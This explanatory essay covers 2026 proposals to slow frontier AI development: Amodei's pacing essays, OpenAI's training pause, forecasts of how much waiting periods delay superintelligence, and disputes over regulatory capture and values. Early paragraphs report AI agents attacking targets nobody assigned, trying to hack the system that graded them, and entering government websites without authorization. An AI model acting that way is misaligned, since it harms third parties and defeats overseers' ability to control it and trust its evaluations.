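People at AI companies have increasingly asked for a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of their employees, asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

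Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) took up the idea in September and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited the same incident in August, along with early signs that a coming model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

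Amodei thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. In 2026 he believed spending an extra year or two on making models follow their developers' intentions could greatly reduce the danger. He also noted that some ways for companies to coordinate a slowdown are legally difficult without government support, a problem the biologists of 1974 did not have.

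Later that month, OpenAI chose on its own to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. When training resumed after only eleven days, the company had tightened its security and cut off internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

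In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and give evaluators access similar to that of employees. A company with a significantly more capable new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

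### How much time the waits would buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects these measures to achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

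| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
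| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |

The six-week delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. A waiting period also sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a 60-day wait loses only 10 days of progress, because the new model would have done the same work in 50. These losses add up, and after six such models the company would be 60 days behind.

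These rough estimates both come from one group's model, so they are not independent. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high and thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The group's forecasts have also moved by much more than the delays it predicts. In August its most bullish member gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029, and by November all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027.

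Even so, 126 days is much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for, and half the time biologists needed to agree on their moratorium. It would help mainly if safeguards or laws were nearly ready when it began. Häggström (2026) makes a harsher version of this complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

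Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

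### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that businesses with many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The arithmetic supports him if a law covers every company. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one with sales of $50 million.

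A law could avoid this by covering only the most capable models. The waiting period already does so, since it applies only to a company that has significantly advanced the frontier. But small models can be harmful too, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about ones that people can download and alter.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before an earlier call for a pause, and Scientific American reported that sceptics read such announcements as business strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition.

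A self-interested company can still propose a good rule. The biologists who called for a moratorium also wanted to avoid outside regulation, and their pause worked. But the London Stationers enforced their own property rights much more reliably than the crown's licensing rules. Companies might likewise enforce a waiting period poorly if outsiders could not verify it, which is a good reason to want independent evaluators inside them.

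### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of these disputes are about facts, such as how much AI speeds up research outside computing, how soon cheap models match expensive ones, and how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Another is whether careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts they can without arguing for it. Better evidence could narrow all of these disagreements, though some of it may arrive too late to be useful.

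People could agree on every fact and still disagree about slowing AI down. Suppose a month's delay postpones treatments that would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. About 500,000 more people would die. If the delay also reduces the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in 10,000, it saves about 800,000 lives on average. Someone who only compares expected deaths would accept the delay. Someone else might refuse to let identifiable patients die to reduce a small and uncertain risk, and a third person might also count the future generations that a disaster would prevent. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

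Who should decide also depends partly on values. Lifland would let the government block dangerous models, although he expects it to decide badly, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. Karpf does not want Amodei to set the pace at all. Amodei has asked for binding law and written that society must have a say, so he and Karpf agree on more than the title of Karpf's article suggests.
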